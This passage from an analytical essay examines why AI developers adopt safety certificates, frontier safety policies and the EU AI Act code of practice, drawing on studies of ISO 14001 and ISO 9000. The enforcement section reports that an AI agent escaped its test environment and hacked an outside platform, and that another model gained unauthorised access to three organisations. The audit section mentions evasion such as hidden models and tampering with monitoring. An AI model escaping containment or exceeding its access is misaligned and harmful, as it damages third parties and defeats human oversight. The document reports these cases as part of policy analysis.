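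King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, tested this on 7,899 American factories from 1995 to 2001. The factories had to report their toxic waste to the government, which gave the researchers a measure of performance that did not depend on the certificate. They predicted each plant's waste, weighted by toxicity, from its industry and number of employees:

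log(waste) = a + b × log(size) + c × log(size)² + residual

A plant that produced more waste than predicted counted as a poor performer, and one that produced less counted as a good one.

The factories also had to say where their ideas for cutting waste came from. King and colleagues took sources such as internal pollution audits or a formal employee suggestion scheme as evidence that a plant had a working environmental management system. They could then separate two decisions that most earlier research had treated as one. They looked at which plants had a working system by 1995, then which of those went on to certify by 2002.

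| Type of plant | More likely to have a working system? | More likely to certify, if it had one? |
|---|---|---|
| Far from its main buyers | No sign of it | Yes |
| In an industry that exports more | No sign of it | Yes |
| Supplier to car makers | No sign of it | Yes |
| In a state with stricter regulation | Yes | No sign of it |
| Poor environmental performer | Yes | Yes |

The table is consistent with the idea that companies certify to inform people who can't inspect them. A distant buyer can't easily visit a factory, so the factory gains more from having an auditor vouch for it. Regulators can inspect the plant themselves, and pressure from them was associated with having a working system but not with being certified. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had announced that they would favour certified suppliers. Suppliers to car makers were certified more often, but there was no sign that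 they were more likely to have a working system in the first place.

The certificate did give outsiders some information. Across the whole sample, certified plants were more likely to have a working system, and plants with a working system tended to improve the following year. Certification itself had no statistically significant effect on improvement. King and colleagues warned against reading this as proof of no effect, since most plants had held their certificates for only a short time. They also used a 1 per cent significance threshold, and the estimate for certification, which was positive, might have been significant at the more usual 5 per cent.

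Certified plants nevertheless performed worse than their peers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A buyer who chose a certified supplier hoping for the cleanest one would, on average, have ended up with a dirtier one. King and colleagues concluded that the certificate was evidence of effort, because it showed buyers that a plant had a system for improving. Dirty plants needed such a system most and had most reason to advertise it. Many plants had adopted such practices before ISO 14001 existed, and the certificate gave them a credible way to show it.

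They concluded from this that, paradoxically, a standard containing useful practices can't distinguish strong performers, because weak performers gain the most from adopting those practices and so will want the certificate too. In the invented AI market, suppose the strict audit leads a careless developer to fix faults that were costing it 1.5 million. The net cost of certifying falls from 3 million to 1.5 million, which is less than the premium of 2 million, so the developer certifies. The standard has made this developer safer, but the certificate is now less useful for identifying developers who were careful all along. Spence had noticed that education, too, may stop working as a signal if it is too productive relative to its cost.

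Other studies of ISO 14001 disagree about which plants it attracted. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which also covers thousands of American factories, reports that the standard attracted plants with better environmental performance, which then improved further. Its results varied a good deal with the choice of comparison group and measure of pollution. The comparison group could matter because, according to a project report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), certified plants were poor performers within their industry but did better than other plants belonging to the same company. A company might well put forward its best factory for certification even if all its factories are worse than its competitors'.

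Evidence from American makers of transport equipment gives some support to the idea that weak performers gain most. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases among the 10 per cent of plants that released the most. But those plants may have been the largest rather than the worst performers, and certification did not reduce off-site releases.

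### What an AI buyer wants to know

A buyer can infer something about how an AI model will behave from its developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only by making two assumptions. The first is that a developer with a good management system on audit day uses it for every model. The second is that developers who use such systems build safer models.

Evidence from ISO 14001 partly supports the second assumption, because factories with working systems improved. King and colleagues could find this out only because the law made factories report their waste. AI has no comparable public record of the harm each company's models cause, so a buyer can't check whether certified developers do better.

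How hard a certificate is to get also depends on things other than safety. Spence pointed out that education may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because one ability may make education easier while another may not. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is easiest for a company with tidy records, a compliance department and certificates for similar ISO standards. A large software company with good paperwork and mediocre testing might pass more easily than a small laboratory whose researchers test thoroughly and write little down. Larger factories were likewise more likely to certify to ISO 14001. The certificate is therefore probably better evidence that a company is orderly than that its model is safe.

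### How much an auditor would need to see

Buyers would learn more from a certificate if the auditor could examine the models as well as the management system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described what this would require for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", each giving the auditor more access than the one before and leaving less to be taken on trust.

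| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
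| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

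Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check that the rule exists and that someone signed the release form. At Level 1, the auditor would try to get the model to carry out such an attack, but would largely accept the company's account of everything else. A Level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, which could reveal that staff had reported only the favourable results. At Level 3, the auditor could look for powerful models that the company had never mentioned.

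Deeper access also raises the cost of passing much more for careless developers than for careful ones. A developer that leaves bad results out of its reports saves money under a Level 1 audit but risks exposure under a Level 2 audit. To pass the Level 2 audit, it would have to do the work that careful developers have already done. A higher fee alone would not separate the two groups, because both would pay it.

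A model test also gives buyers information in a way that Spence's education does not. Even if every developer passes and the results can't show which is best, buyers still learn that each model withstood a certain attack. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to let companies fix faults before publishing the results. This would bring the ISO 14001 paradox into AI auditing, since some careless developers would pass with the auditor's help, though that should matter little to a buyer who only needs a safe model.

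An accurate audit can still mislead buyers if it covers the wrong thing. The auditor may test a company's public chatbot while its staff use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses a dangerous request may help if the user splits the request into harmless-looking parts across several conversations. Thieves could also copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without the safety filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when something important changes, since connecting a model to a new tool can make last month's tests irrelevant. ISO/IEC 42001's yearly surveillance audits would be too slow to catch such changes.

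Most AI audits fell far short of this standard when the proposal appeared. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, among the first Level 1 audits. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They thought Level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and Levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

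Most customers would see only a summary of the results, because the full report would contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers. The proposal therefore calls for every report to state the audit's level and what the auditor left out. If companies could advertise an audit without stating its level, few would pay a million dollars for Level 2 when Level 1 costs about half as much.

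## Why do organisations in one field adopt the same standards?

Companies may want AI safety standards because they provide legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation's conduct is proper by the norms of its field. A "No Smoking" sign gives a factory owner legitimacy, because an owner who never put one up will look negligent if the factory burns down. The sign isn't a signal in Spence's sense, because it costs almost nothing and a careless owner can afford one as easily as a careful owner can. If companies adopt AI safety standards for legitimacy, a standard could spread through a whole industry even if no customer paid extra for it and no model became safer.

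### Why organisations have safety departments

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) challenged older theories that organisations create departments, job titles and written procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. Researchers who studied organisations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and that inspections were too vague to control much, so efficiency alone could not explain why organisations kept adding more formal structure.

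Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations draw on society's ready-made ideas about what a proper organisation contains. They called these ideas "myths", because people take their value for granted without checking what they do for the work itself. As the public became concerned about accidents and pollution, for example, organisations set up safety departments and programmes. A company with a safety department can point to it when asked what it did to prevent an accident. Without one, it is open to a charge of negligence, which can be expensive. Meyer and Rowan noted that large employers without medical facilities for their workers faced higher insurance premiums and greater legal liability.

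A structure can help an organisation in this way even if nobody there uses it. Meyer and Rowan described companies that employ economists whose analyses nobody may read or believe. The analyses reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can point to them as evidence that they decided prudently. An AI company's list of risks could serve the same purpose. If its chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the company's lawyers can present the list even if no engineer has read it.

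Meyer and Rowan concluded that organisations with the approved structures attract more resources and are more likely to survive, however efficient they are. They expected this to matter most where outsiders have trouble judging the product. A car maker with proper procedures will still struggle if its cars are bad, because customers and governments can inspect them. A school's graduates are harder to inspect, so schools rely more on having qualified teachers and recognised courses. AI developers face both situations, since customers can judge a model's code much more easily than its safety. Legitimacy should therefore affect how a developer manages safety more than how well its models write code.

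Powerful organisations also help write the rules that others must follow. Meyer and Rowan's example was car makers trying to influence the legal definition of a satisfactory car. Oracle, a large American software company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, says it took an active part in developing the standard. A company that helps write a standard will probably find it easy to meet, and gains an advantage if competitors who find it harder have to meet it too.

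The theory is hard to test because people can describe almost any adoption, after the fact, as a search for legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan would be wrong about the purpose of safety departments if companies could close them without losing the support of investors, insurers or courts. The theory would also be wrong if outsiders ignored an organisation's structure and rewarded only its results.

### Pressure, imitation and shared training

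In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked what makes organisations so similar. They noticed that managers with good reasons for changing their organisations paradoxically make them more alike. They called this process institutional isomorphism and divided it into coercive, mimetic and normative forms.

Coercive isomorphism happens when organisations become alike under pressure from those they depend on. For example, a start-up that sells most of its software to one bank might get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because the bank's procurement team asks for one. Its motive is commercial, like that of vendors who get SOC 2 reports. But if every start-up in the field depends on the same few banks, they will all end up with the same certificate. This explanation would be weaker if start-ups without such customers got certified just as often.

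Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organisations copy others because they are uncertain what to do. AI developers have no agreed way to measure whether a very capable model is safe enough to release. A developer that needs a safety policy may therefore start from one that a respected competitor has published, since it is hard to blame a company for doing what the leaders do. If this explanation is right, developers should copy less as they get better at measuring risk. Evidence that they copied just as much after measurement improved, or that their policies differed in ways that matched the risks of their products, would count against it.

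In normative isomorphism, organisations become alike because their staff share training and professions. A security manager who has run an ISO/IEC 27001 system at two companies may see adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which has the same structure, as the obvious choice at a third. If this explanation is right, companies that hire such managers should be more likely than others to get certified. Even if they are, a researcher would have to check whether the hiring came before the decision to get certified, because a company that has already decided may hire someone to handle it.

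### Early adopters and late adopters

If organisations first adopt a practice because it is useful and later because it is expected, those with the greatest need should adopt it first, and need should matter less as the practice spreads. In 1983 Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested this on American cities that reformed their civil service between 1880 and 1935, replacing political favours with formal rules for hiring staff. Cities that adopted the reform before 1915 seemed to be dealing with specific problems in their administrations. After that, a city's characteristics did little to predict whether it would adopt. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the later cities adopted the reform because it had become the accepted way to run a city.

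That conclusion depends on ruling out other reasons for the later adoptions. The later cities may have had practical problems too, of a kind the researchers had not measured.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, tested this more directly by looking at what organisations adopted as well as when. They used survey answers and archival records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, an approach to reducing errors and improving performance that hospitals could put together in different ways. They compared each hospital's programme with the usual pattern among other adopters. Early adopters tailored their programmes to become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the usual version.

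The hospitals' contacts with each other also mattered. According to *Customization or conformity?*, AcaWiki's summary of the study, the researchers expected an early adopter to tailor its programme more if its partner hospitals had also adopted, perhaps because it could learn from their experience. They expected a late adopter with many such partners to conform more. The results strongly supported their framework. Simple exposure to a practice doesn't explain this pattern well, because the same kind of contact was associated with opposite behaviour in early and late adopters.

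The researchers also expected hospitals that conformed more to be less efficient, and according to AcaWiki the evidence fitted this too. This counts against a more favourable explanation for the late adopters' conformity, that the early hospitals had found the best version and the others sensibly used it. Copying a proven method should have made hospitals more efficient. However, the late adopters may have been worse run in the first place and would have gained little from any version.

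In *SMEs and Certified Management Standards*, Iatridis, Kuznetsov and Whyman (2016) studied small and medium-sized Greek firms certified to ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001, a standard for health and safety at work. These firms are a closer comparison for AI because they held outside certificates. Earlier adopters responded more to professional norms and the prospect of running their businesses better, and they followed the standards' requirements more diligently. Later adopters responded more to pressure and imitation, and were less likely to commit fully to the requirements.

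The sample included only firms that held certificates, which may exaggerate the difference. Early adopters who cared little about the standard had more time to let their certificates lapse, and those that did would be missing from the sample. The remaining early adopters would then look more committed than the original group was.

ISO/IEC 42001 is still new and apparently rare, so today's certified companies count as early adopters. The older studies suggest that they will be more diligent than later adopters. But many of them already hold several other ISO certificates and may add another as a matter of routine, so early certification alone would not show that a company is diligent. How much the company tailored its management system would be a better guide. A company that wrote an impact assessment around the particular people its product could harm would resemble the early hospitals, while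 one that filled in a consultant's template would resemble the late ones.

### How ISO 9000 spread between countries

The number of ISO 9000 certificates worldwide rose from 46,571 in September 1993, when 28,096 of them were in the United Kingdom, to 271,847 in December 1998. Over the same period, Thailand's total rose from nine to 1,236. Certification spread even though it cost a company about $187,000 on average in 1996 and studies disagreed about whether it improved quality. In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) used data from 85 countries to investigate why it spread internationally.

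To measure coercive pressure, they used government spending and foreign companies' investment, each as a share of the economy. Many governments and multinational companies wanted certified suppliers, so certificates should have been more common where these buyers were more important. To measure normative influence, they counted the articles each country's residents had written on engineering, manufacturing and quality, relative to its population.

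They also measured how much each country was exposed to certificates through its trading partners:

trade influence on country A = sum over other countries of (certificates there) × (share of A's trade with that country)²

The measure multiplies each trading partner's certificates by the square of its share of a country's trade, which gives most of the weight to the country's main partners. If a neighbour with 8,000 certificates accounts for half of the trade, it contributes 8,000 × 0.5², or 2,000. If it accounts for only a tenth, it contributes 80.

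A different measure captured imitation between competitors:

competitive influence on country A = sum over other countries of (certificates there) × (similarity of that country's trade to A's)

Similarity here is the correlation between the types of goods that the two countries export and import. Two countries that both sell clothes and buy machinery would score highly even if they never traded with each other.

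The researchers predicted a country's certificates from the previous year's value of each measure. They controlled for the size of the country's workforce, income per person and other factors, including lasting differences between countries. Because they used logarithms, their estimates can be read roughly as percentages.

| Measure | Type of influence | Change in certificates associated with a 10% increase |
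|---|---|---|
| Government spending | Coercive | 4.5% |
| Foreign investment | Coercive | 3.6% |
| Technical articles | Normative | 0.2%, not statistically significant |
| Trade influence | Could be any of the three | 7.1% |
| Competitive influence | Mimetic | 1.4% |

A 10 per cent increase was much more unusual for some measures than for others. Government spending as a share of the economy changes slowly, but the number of certificates worldwide grew nearly sixfold in five years, so the measures of trade and competitive influence could easily rise by 10 per cent in a few months.

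The evidence is strongest for foreign investment and trade influence, because both results held when Guler and colleagues repeated the analysis with other statistical methods. The effects of government spending and competitive influence lost statistical significance under one of these methods, ordinary least squares, which the researchers considered unsuitable for counts of certificates. The effect of technical articles became significant under two of the alternative methods. The researchers suspected that their main method missed this effect because it looks at changes within each country, and technical knowledge changes slowly. So the study gives little support to the normative explanation but doesn't refute it.

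Trade influence had a strong effect, but it is difficult to interpret. A Thai factory might get certified because a German customer insists, because its managers have come to share the customer's idea of good practice, or because they are unsure what foreign buyers want and copy what German companies do. Guler and colleagues acknowledged that these three forms of isomorphism are hard to separate in practice.

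*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) describes a possible sequence that starts with customers. European companies got certified in large numbers and then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. Once the standard had reached a new country this way, it spread to companies there that did not export directly to Europe. The suppliers were clearly under pressure from their customers. The later companies may have been imitating the suppliers, but the suppliers may also have passed the demand on to them.

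### What AI companies said about their certificates

Several well-known technology companies announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates within a few weeks of each other. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024. Cognizant (2024), an IT services company, followed on 16 December, and Google Cloud two days later in the post *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024). Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Microsoft followed later that year with a certificate for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

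| Company | Announced | Claim to be early | Who the certificate was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | "first major cloud service provider" | Customers |
| Cognizant | 16 December 2024 | "first global IT service company" | Businesses choosing a partner |
| Google Cloud (Manfra) | 18 December 2024 | None | Customers, including those with their own rules to comply with |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | "one of the first frontier AI labs" | "our partners and the public" |

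Three of the four companies claimed to be first, or among the first, in a category that excluded some of the others. This suggests that they wanted to stand out from their direct competitors. A company that only wanted to avoid looking different from its peers would have less reason to advertise being early. One motive can lead to the other, though, because once one cloud provider advertises a certificate, its competitors have to explain why they don't have one.

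Most of the companies' stated reasons concern customers. Cognizant's chief executive spoke of what "businesses demand" from their partners. Manfra wrote that the certificate would support customers' own compliance efforts, and mentioned the EU's AI Act. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page of answers for customers, suggests that AWS's certificate may make it easier for them to get their own. Anthropic also mentioned the public, most of whom will never vet it as a supplier. That is the clearest appeal to legitimacy in the four announcements, although a good public reputation also helps sell software.

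AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic all described the certificate as "independent validation" and said it gave "further assurance" or "further assurances". They may have copied each other, but these phrases are common among compliance professionals, which would make the similarity normative. The wording may also have come from an auditor. The American firm Schellman certified AWS, Anthropic and Oracle, and an auditor with several clients can easily pass on phrases, methods and news of who else is applying.

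### Were they copying each other?

AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification first, but Anthropic, Google Cloud and Cognizant had almost certainly started work on theirs by then. Guler and colleagues reported that getting an ISO 9000 certificate took between nine months and more than two years. Companies that already have an ISO/IEC 27001 system can probably get through ISO/IEC 42001 faster, but Anthropic's announcement came less than eleven weeks after AWS's. The three companies could still have been imitating AWS if they had heard about its plans, for instance from an auditor or a former colleague.

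A shared starting point explains the timing more simply. No company could be certified before the standard came out in December 2023, or get an accredited certificate until an auditor was accredited to issue one. Several companies that applied months apart could therefore have been waiting for the same auditor and finished at about the same time, even if they knew nothing of each other's plans.

Customers could have had the same effect. AWS and Google Cloud sell to many of the same large companies. If those companies added a question about ISO/IEC 42001 to their questionnaires in early 2024, both providers would have started work soon afterwards. For the same reason, Guler and colleagues did not treat similar behaviour among countries that sold to the same foreign markets as proof of competition, since the countries might just have been responding to the same buyers.

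Adoption dates can be misleading, as frontier safety policies show. In these policies, developers of the most advanced models set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. Each developer writes its own voluntary commitments and doesn't have to wait for an auditor, so it could copy a competitor's policy in weeks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs within about a week in February 2025.

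Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published AI safety policies in February 2025 because they had a shared deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they were among 16 companies that promised governments they would publish such policies by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. The publication dates alone could wrongly suggest that the three companies were copying each other. Imitation may still have influenced the promise itself, since a company that refused to sign would have stood out among its competitors.

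The earlier policies are harder to explain. OpenAI had time to copy Anthropic's framework, which came out three months before its own. But the British government had also asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Shared professional background may also explain the similarity, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and staff at both companies had been discussing the same risks for years.

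The contents of the policies are more informative than the dates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used the same basic design, in which stronger safeguards apply once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, but they named and defined the levels differently. This looks more like the early hospitals, which adapted a common idea, than the late ones. To find out whether later developers are copying, a researcher could score each new policy for its similarity to earlier ones, then check whether the differences match differences in the developers' models. For example, a developer that releases its models' weights for anyone to download can't withdraw them afterwards. If its policy relied on switching off access to a dangerous model, that would suggest someone had copied the text without thinking about it.

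### What would settle the question

The most useful missing fact about certificates is when each company decided to seek one. The date it hired its auditor or approved the budget would be a reasonable substitute. If Google Cloud hired its auditor before AWS had told anyone about its plans, Google Cloud was not copying AWS.

Researchers would also need to know which customers had asked for the certificate, and when. Tenders and old security questionnaires would provide this. With records from enough companies, they could estimate an equation of this form, much as Guler and colleagues did for countries:

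chance that a company starts this month = baseline + a × (customers asking for the certificate) + b × (competitors known to have started) + c × (staff hired from certified companies)

A large value of a would suggest that pressure drives adoption, a large b would suggest imitation, and a large c would suggest shared training. The estimate of b would be the least reliable, because any customer demand missing from the data would tend to affect competitors at the same time and so look like imitation. The sample would also have to include companies that never sought a certificate. If many of them had the same customers and certified competitors as the adopters, pressure and imitation must both be weaker than data on adopters alone would suggest.

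Imitation may explain certification better than it explains the practices being certified. King and colleagues found that American factories had different reasons for adopting environmental management systems than for getting them certified. An AI company might likewise develop its testing for its own reasons and only later copy a competitor's decision to have an auditor certify the management system that covers it.

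A sudden change in what customers want would be a stronger test, because researchers wouldn't need a complete record of everyone's demands. Suppose a large government buyer stopped asking for ISO/IEC 42001 while private customers' demands stayed the same. Vendors that had certified for that buyer should start dropping their certificates at renewal, up to three years later. If those vendors kept renewing for as long as their competitors did, the buyer's demand could not be the reason they stayed certified.

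## Do companies adopt standards to prepare for regulation or to prevent it?

Law can give companies three reasons to adopt a voluntary standard. A company may expect a law and want to be ready for it. A law may reward companies that follow a standard, for instance with a defence in court. Or a company may hope that legislators will leave its industry alone if it already appears to behave well. These motives are easy to confuse because they all lead companies to adopt standards when politicians are discussing regulation, but they should lead to different behaviour later. A company preparing for a law has less reason to hurry if legislators postpone it, while a company hoping to prevent one has most reason to act when the law looks likely but has not yet passed.

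### Getting ready for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. These systems must be accurate enough for their purpose, and people must be able to oversee them, but the Act doesn't set a figure for accuracy or a design for oversight. European standards are meant to supply such details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their experts draft it. If the Commission finds that the standard fits the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

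From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. A company can comply with the law without following the standard, but it must then show that its own methods are good enough. The benefit is larger for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they apply the European standards in full. Otherwise, an approved outside body must do it.

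ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, explains that the international standard covers the general management of AI, while the European standard covers the specific legal duties of providers of high-risk systems. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore accept a risk to job applicants that the Act forbids.

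CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard for the AI Act in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls, and it will give the presumption of conformity once the Commission recognises it. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

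| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| July 2026 | First European standard for high-risk systems comes out |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine model developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

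Some companies are using ISO/IEC 42001 to prepare for the Act anyway. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the British arm of TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, did this while building an AI assistant for its staff. The company compared the standard's requirements with its existing management systems, including those for information security and quality. It found that AI risks, monitoring and continuous improvement needed most of the work.

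Reyero Lobo and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company, called ISO/IEC 42001 a "harmonised" standard, the EU's term for standards that can give a presumption of conformity. It is not one, and if managers elsewhere make the same mistake, some companies may be seeking certification for a legal benefit it doesn't bring. A company can still reuse its risk records and assigned duties when the Act applies. But an assistant that finds documents for employees would probably not count as high-risk, and the company first monitored it by the number of messages and users, the response time and the length of sessions, which are not very informative about safety.

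CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards, because the ISO certificate is known worldwide and the European standard has legal force in the EU. Small vendors may struggle to pay for both. Some companies seem to prefer the ISO standard to the law. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video software company, told CEPA that rigid regimes such as the AI Act have trouble keeping pace with the technology. He said standards had given Synthesia a structure for managing AI risks.

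Researchers could use the postponement of the EU's August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems to test how far companies adopt standards to prepare for regulation. If preparation was the main motive, companies that sell these systems in Europe should have slowed their certification work once they learned of the delay, while companies with no European customers should have carried on as before. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

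### What the EU's code of practice offers

Developers of general-purpose models had to obey the AI Act from August 2025, before any European standard for them existed. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the code, published in July 2025, fills that gap until European standards take effect. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

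Signing the code gives developers less legal protection than a presumption of conformity does. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, but developers still have to carry out its measures, and the Commission can still find that they have broken the law.

In exchange, signatories get a more predictable relationship with the regulator. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised them a "clear, collaborative route to compliance". In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission offers signatories "increased trust". Developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines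 also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the regulator will know less about how they work.

Signing the EU code of practice can also save a company money. Fines for model developers can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

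The code therefore combines two of the legal motives. Its measures help a developer prepare for enforcement, and signing it gives the developer an advantage over those that take the same measures without signing.

### Who signed, and who refused

The first list of signatories had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not among them. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed any part of the code.

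Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal in July 2025. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers. He also objected to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though his short statement did not list them.

Meta still has to obey the Act. By refusing to sign the code, it gave up the smoother relationship with the regulator but kept its freedom to choose how to comply and avoided promising anything the Act might not require. If Kaplan was right that the code goes beyond the Act, a signatory takes on extra work for which the Commission can hold it to account, while a non-signatory can argue about each duty separately.

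xAI's reasons were narrower. In its announcement it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". The copyright chapter commits developers to respect websites' instructions not to collect their content and to take steps to stop models from reproducing protected works. Any developer that trains on text from the web could find these measures expensive, whatever it thinks about safety.

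Some signatories had similar objections. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that Google would sign but worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. So a company's decision to sign doesn't reliably show whether it liked the code. Google and Meta both have large businesses in Europe to protect, but Google judged that the benefits of signing outweighed the drawbacks and Meta decided the opposite. Exposure to the European market therefore can't fully explain their choices.

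The refusals suggest what developers object to in an external standard. In Seoul in 2024, Meta and xAI had both promised to publish their own safety policies, with limits that each company could choose and later change. The EU's code also lets developers set criteria for acceptable risk, but it adds measures that somebody else has written, and a regulator can ask whether the developer carried them out. Meta accepted the Seoul promise but rejected the code, which suggests that control over the rules was one of the things it did not want to give up.

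Codes attract more companies when they require less. By August 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security. The comparison is rough, because far more companies produce AI-generated content than train general-purpose models.

### What happened when enforcement began

In late August 2026, within weeks of gaining new investigatory powers, the Commission's AI Office sent two sets of requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A request is an early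 step and does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

Companies that sign the code can still face questions from the regulator. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

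These requests are a poor test of whether signatories get gentler treatment, because any regulator would have asked questions after incidents like these. The requests about training data are more informative because the AI Office singled out companies that had not talked to it. This suggests that cooperation spares a developer some formal attention. The Commission has not published the recipients' names, so we don't know whether Meta has faced more questions than the signatories.

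The value of signing the code also depends on how strictly the Commission enforces the Act. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). President Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" over its fines on American technology companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, said that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If developers conclude that the Commission won't fine anyone, they will have little reason to accept the code's obligations in return for the protection it offers.

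### Defences in American state law

Some American states give companies that follow a recognised framework a defence against legal claims. The idea came from data security. A 2018 Ohio law lets a company that suffers a data breach defend itself against certain lawsuits by proving that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

Texas has a defence of this kind for AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and forbids developing or deploying AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a supplement to its main framework) or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing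 AI risks. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company certified to it could argue that the standard qualifies.

This defence gives companies only a weak reason to adopt a standard. A company that discovers a violation through testing or a complaint can use the defence without following any framework. Companies also get 60 days to fix a problem before the state's attorney general can sue. Since most of the prohibitions require bad intent, an ordinary software company runs little risk of breaking them.

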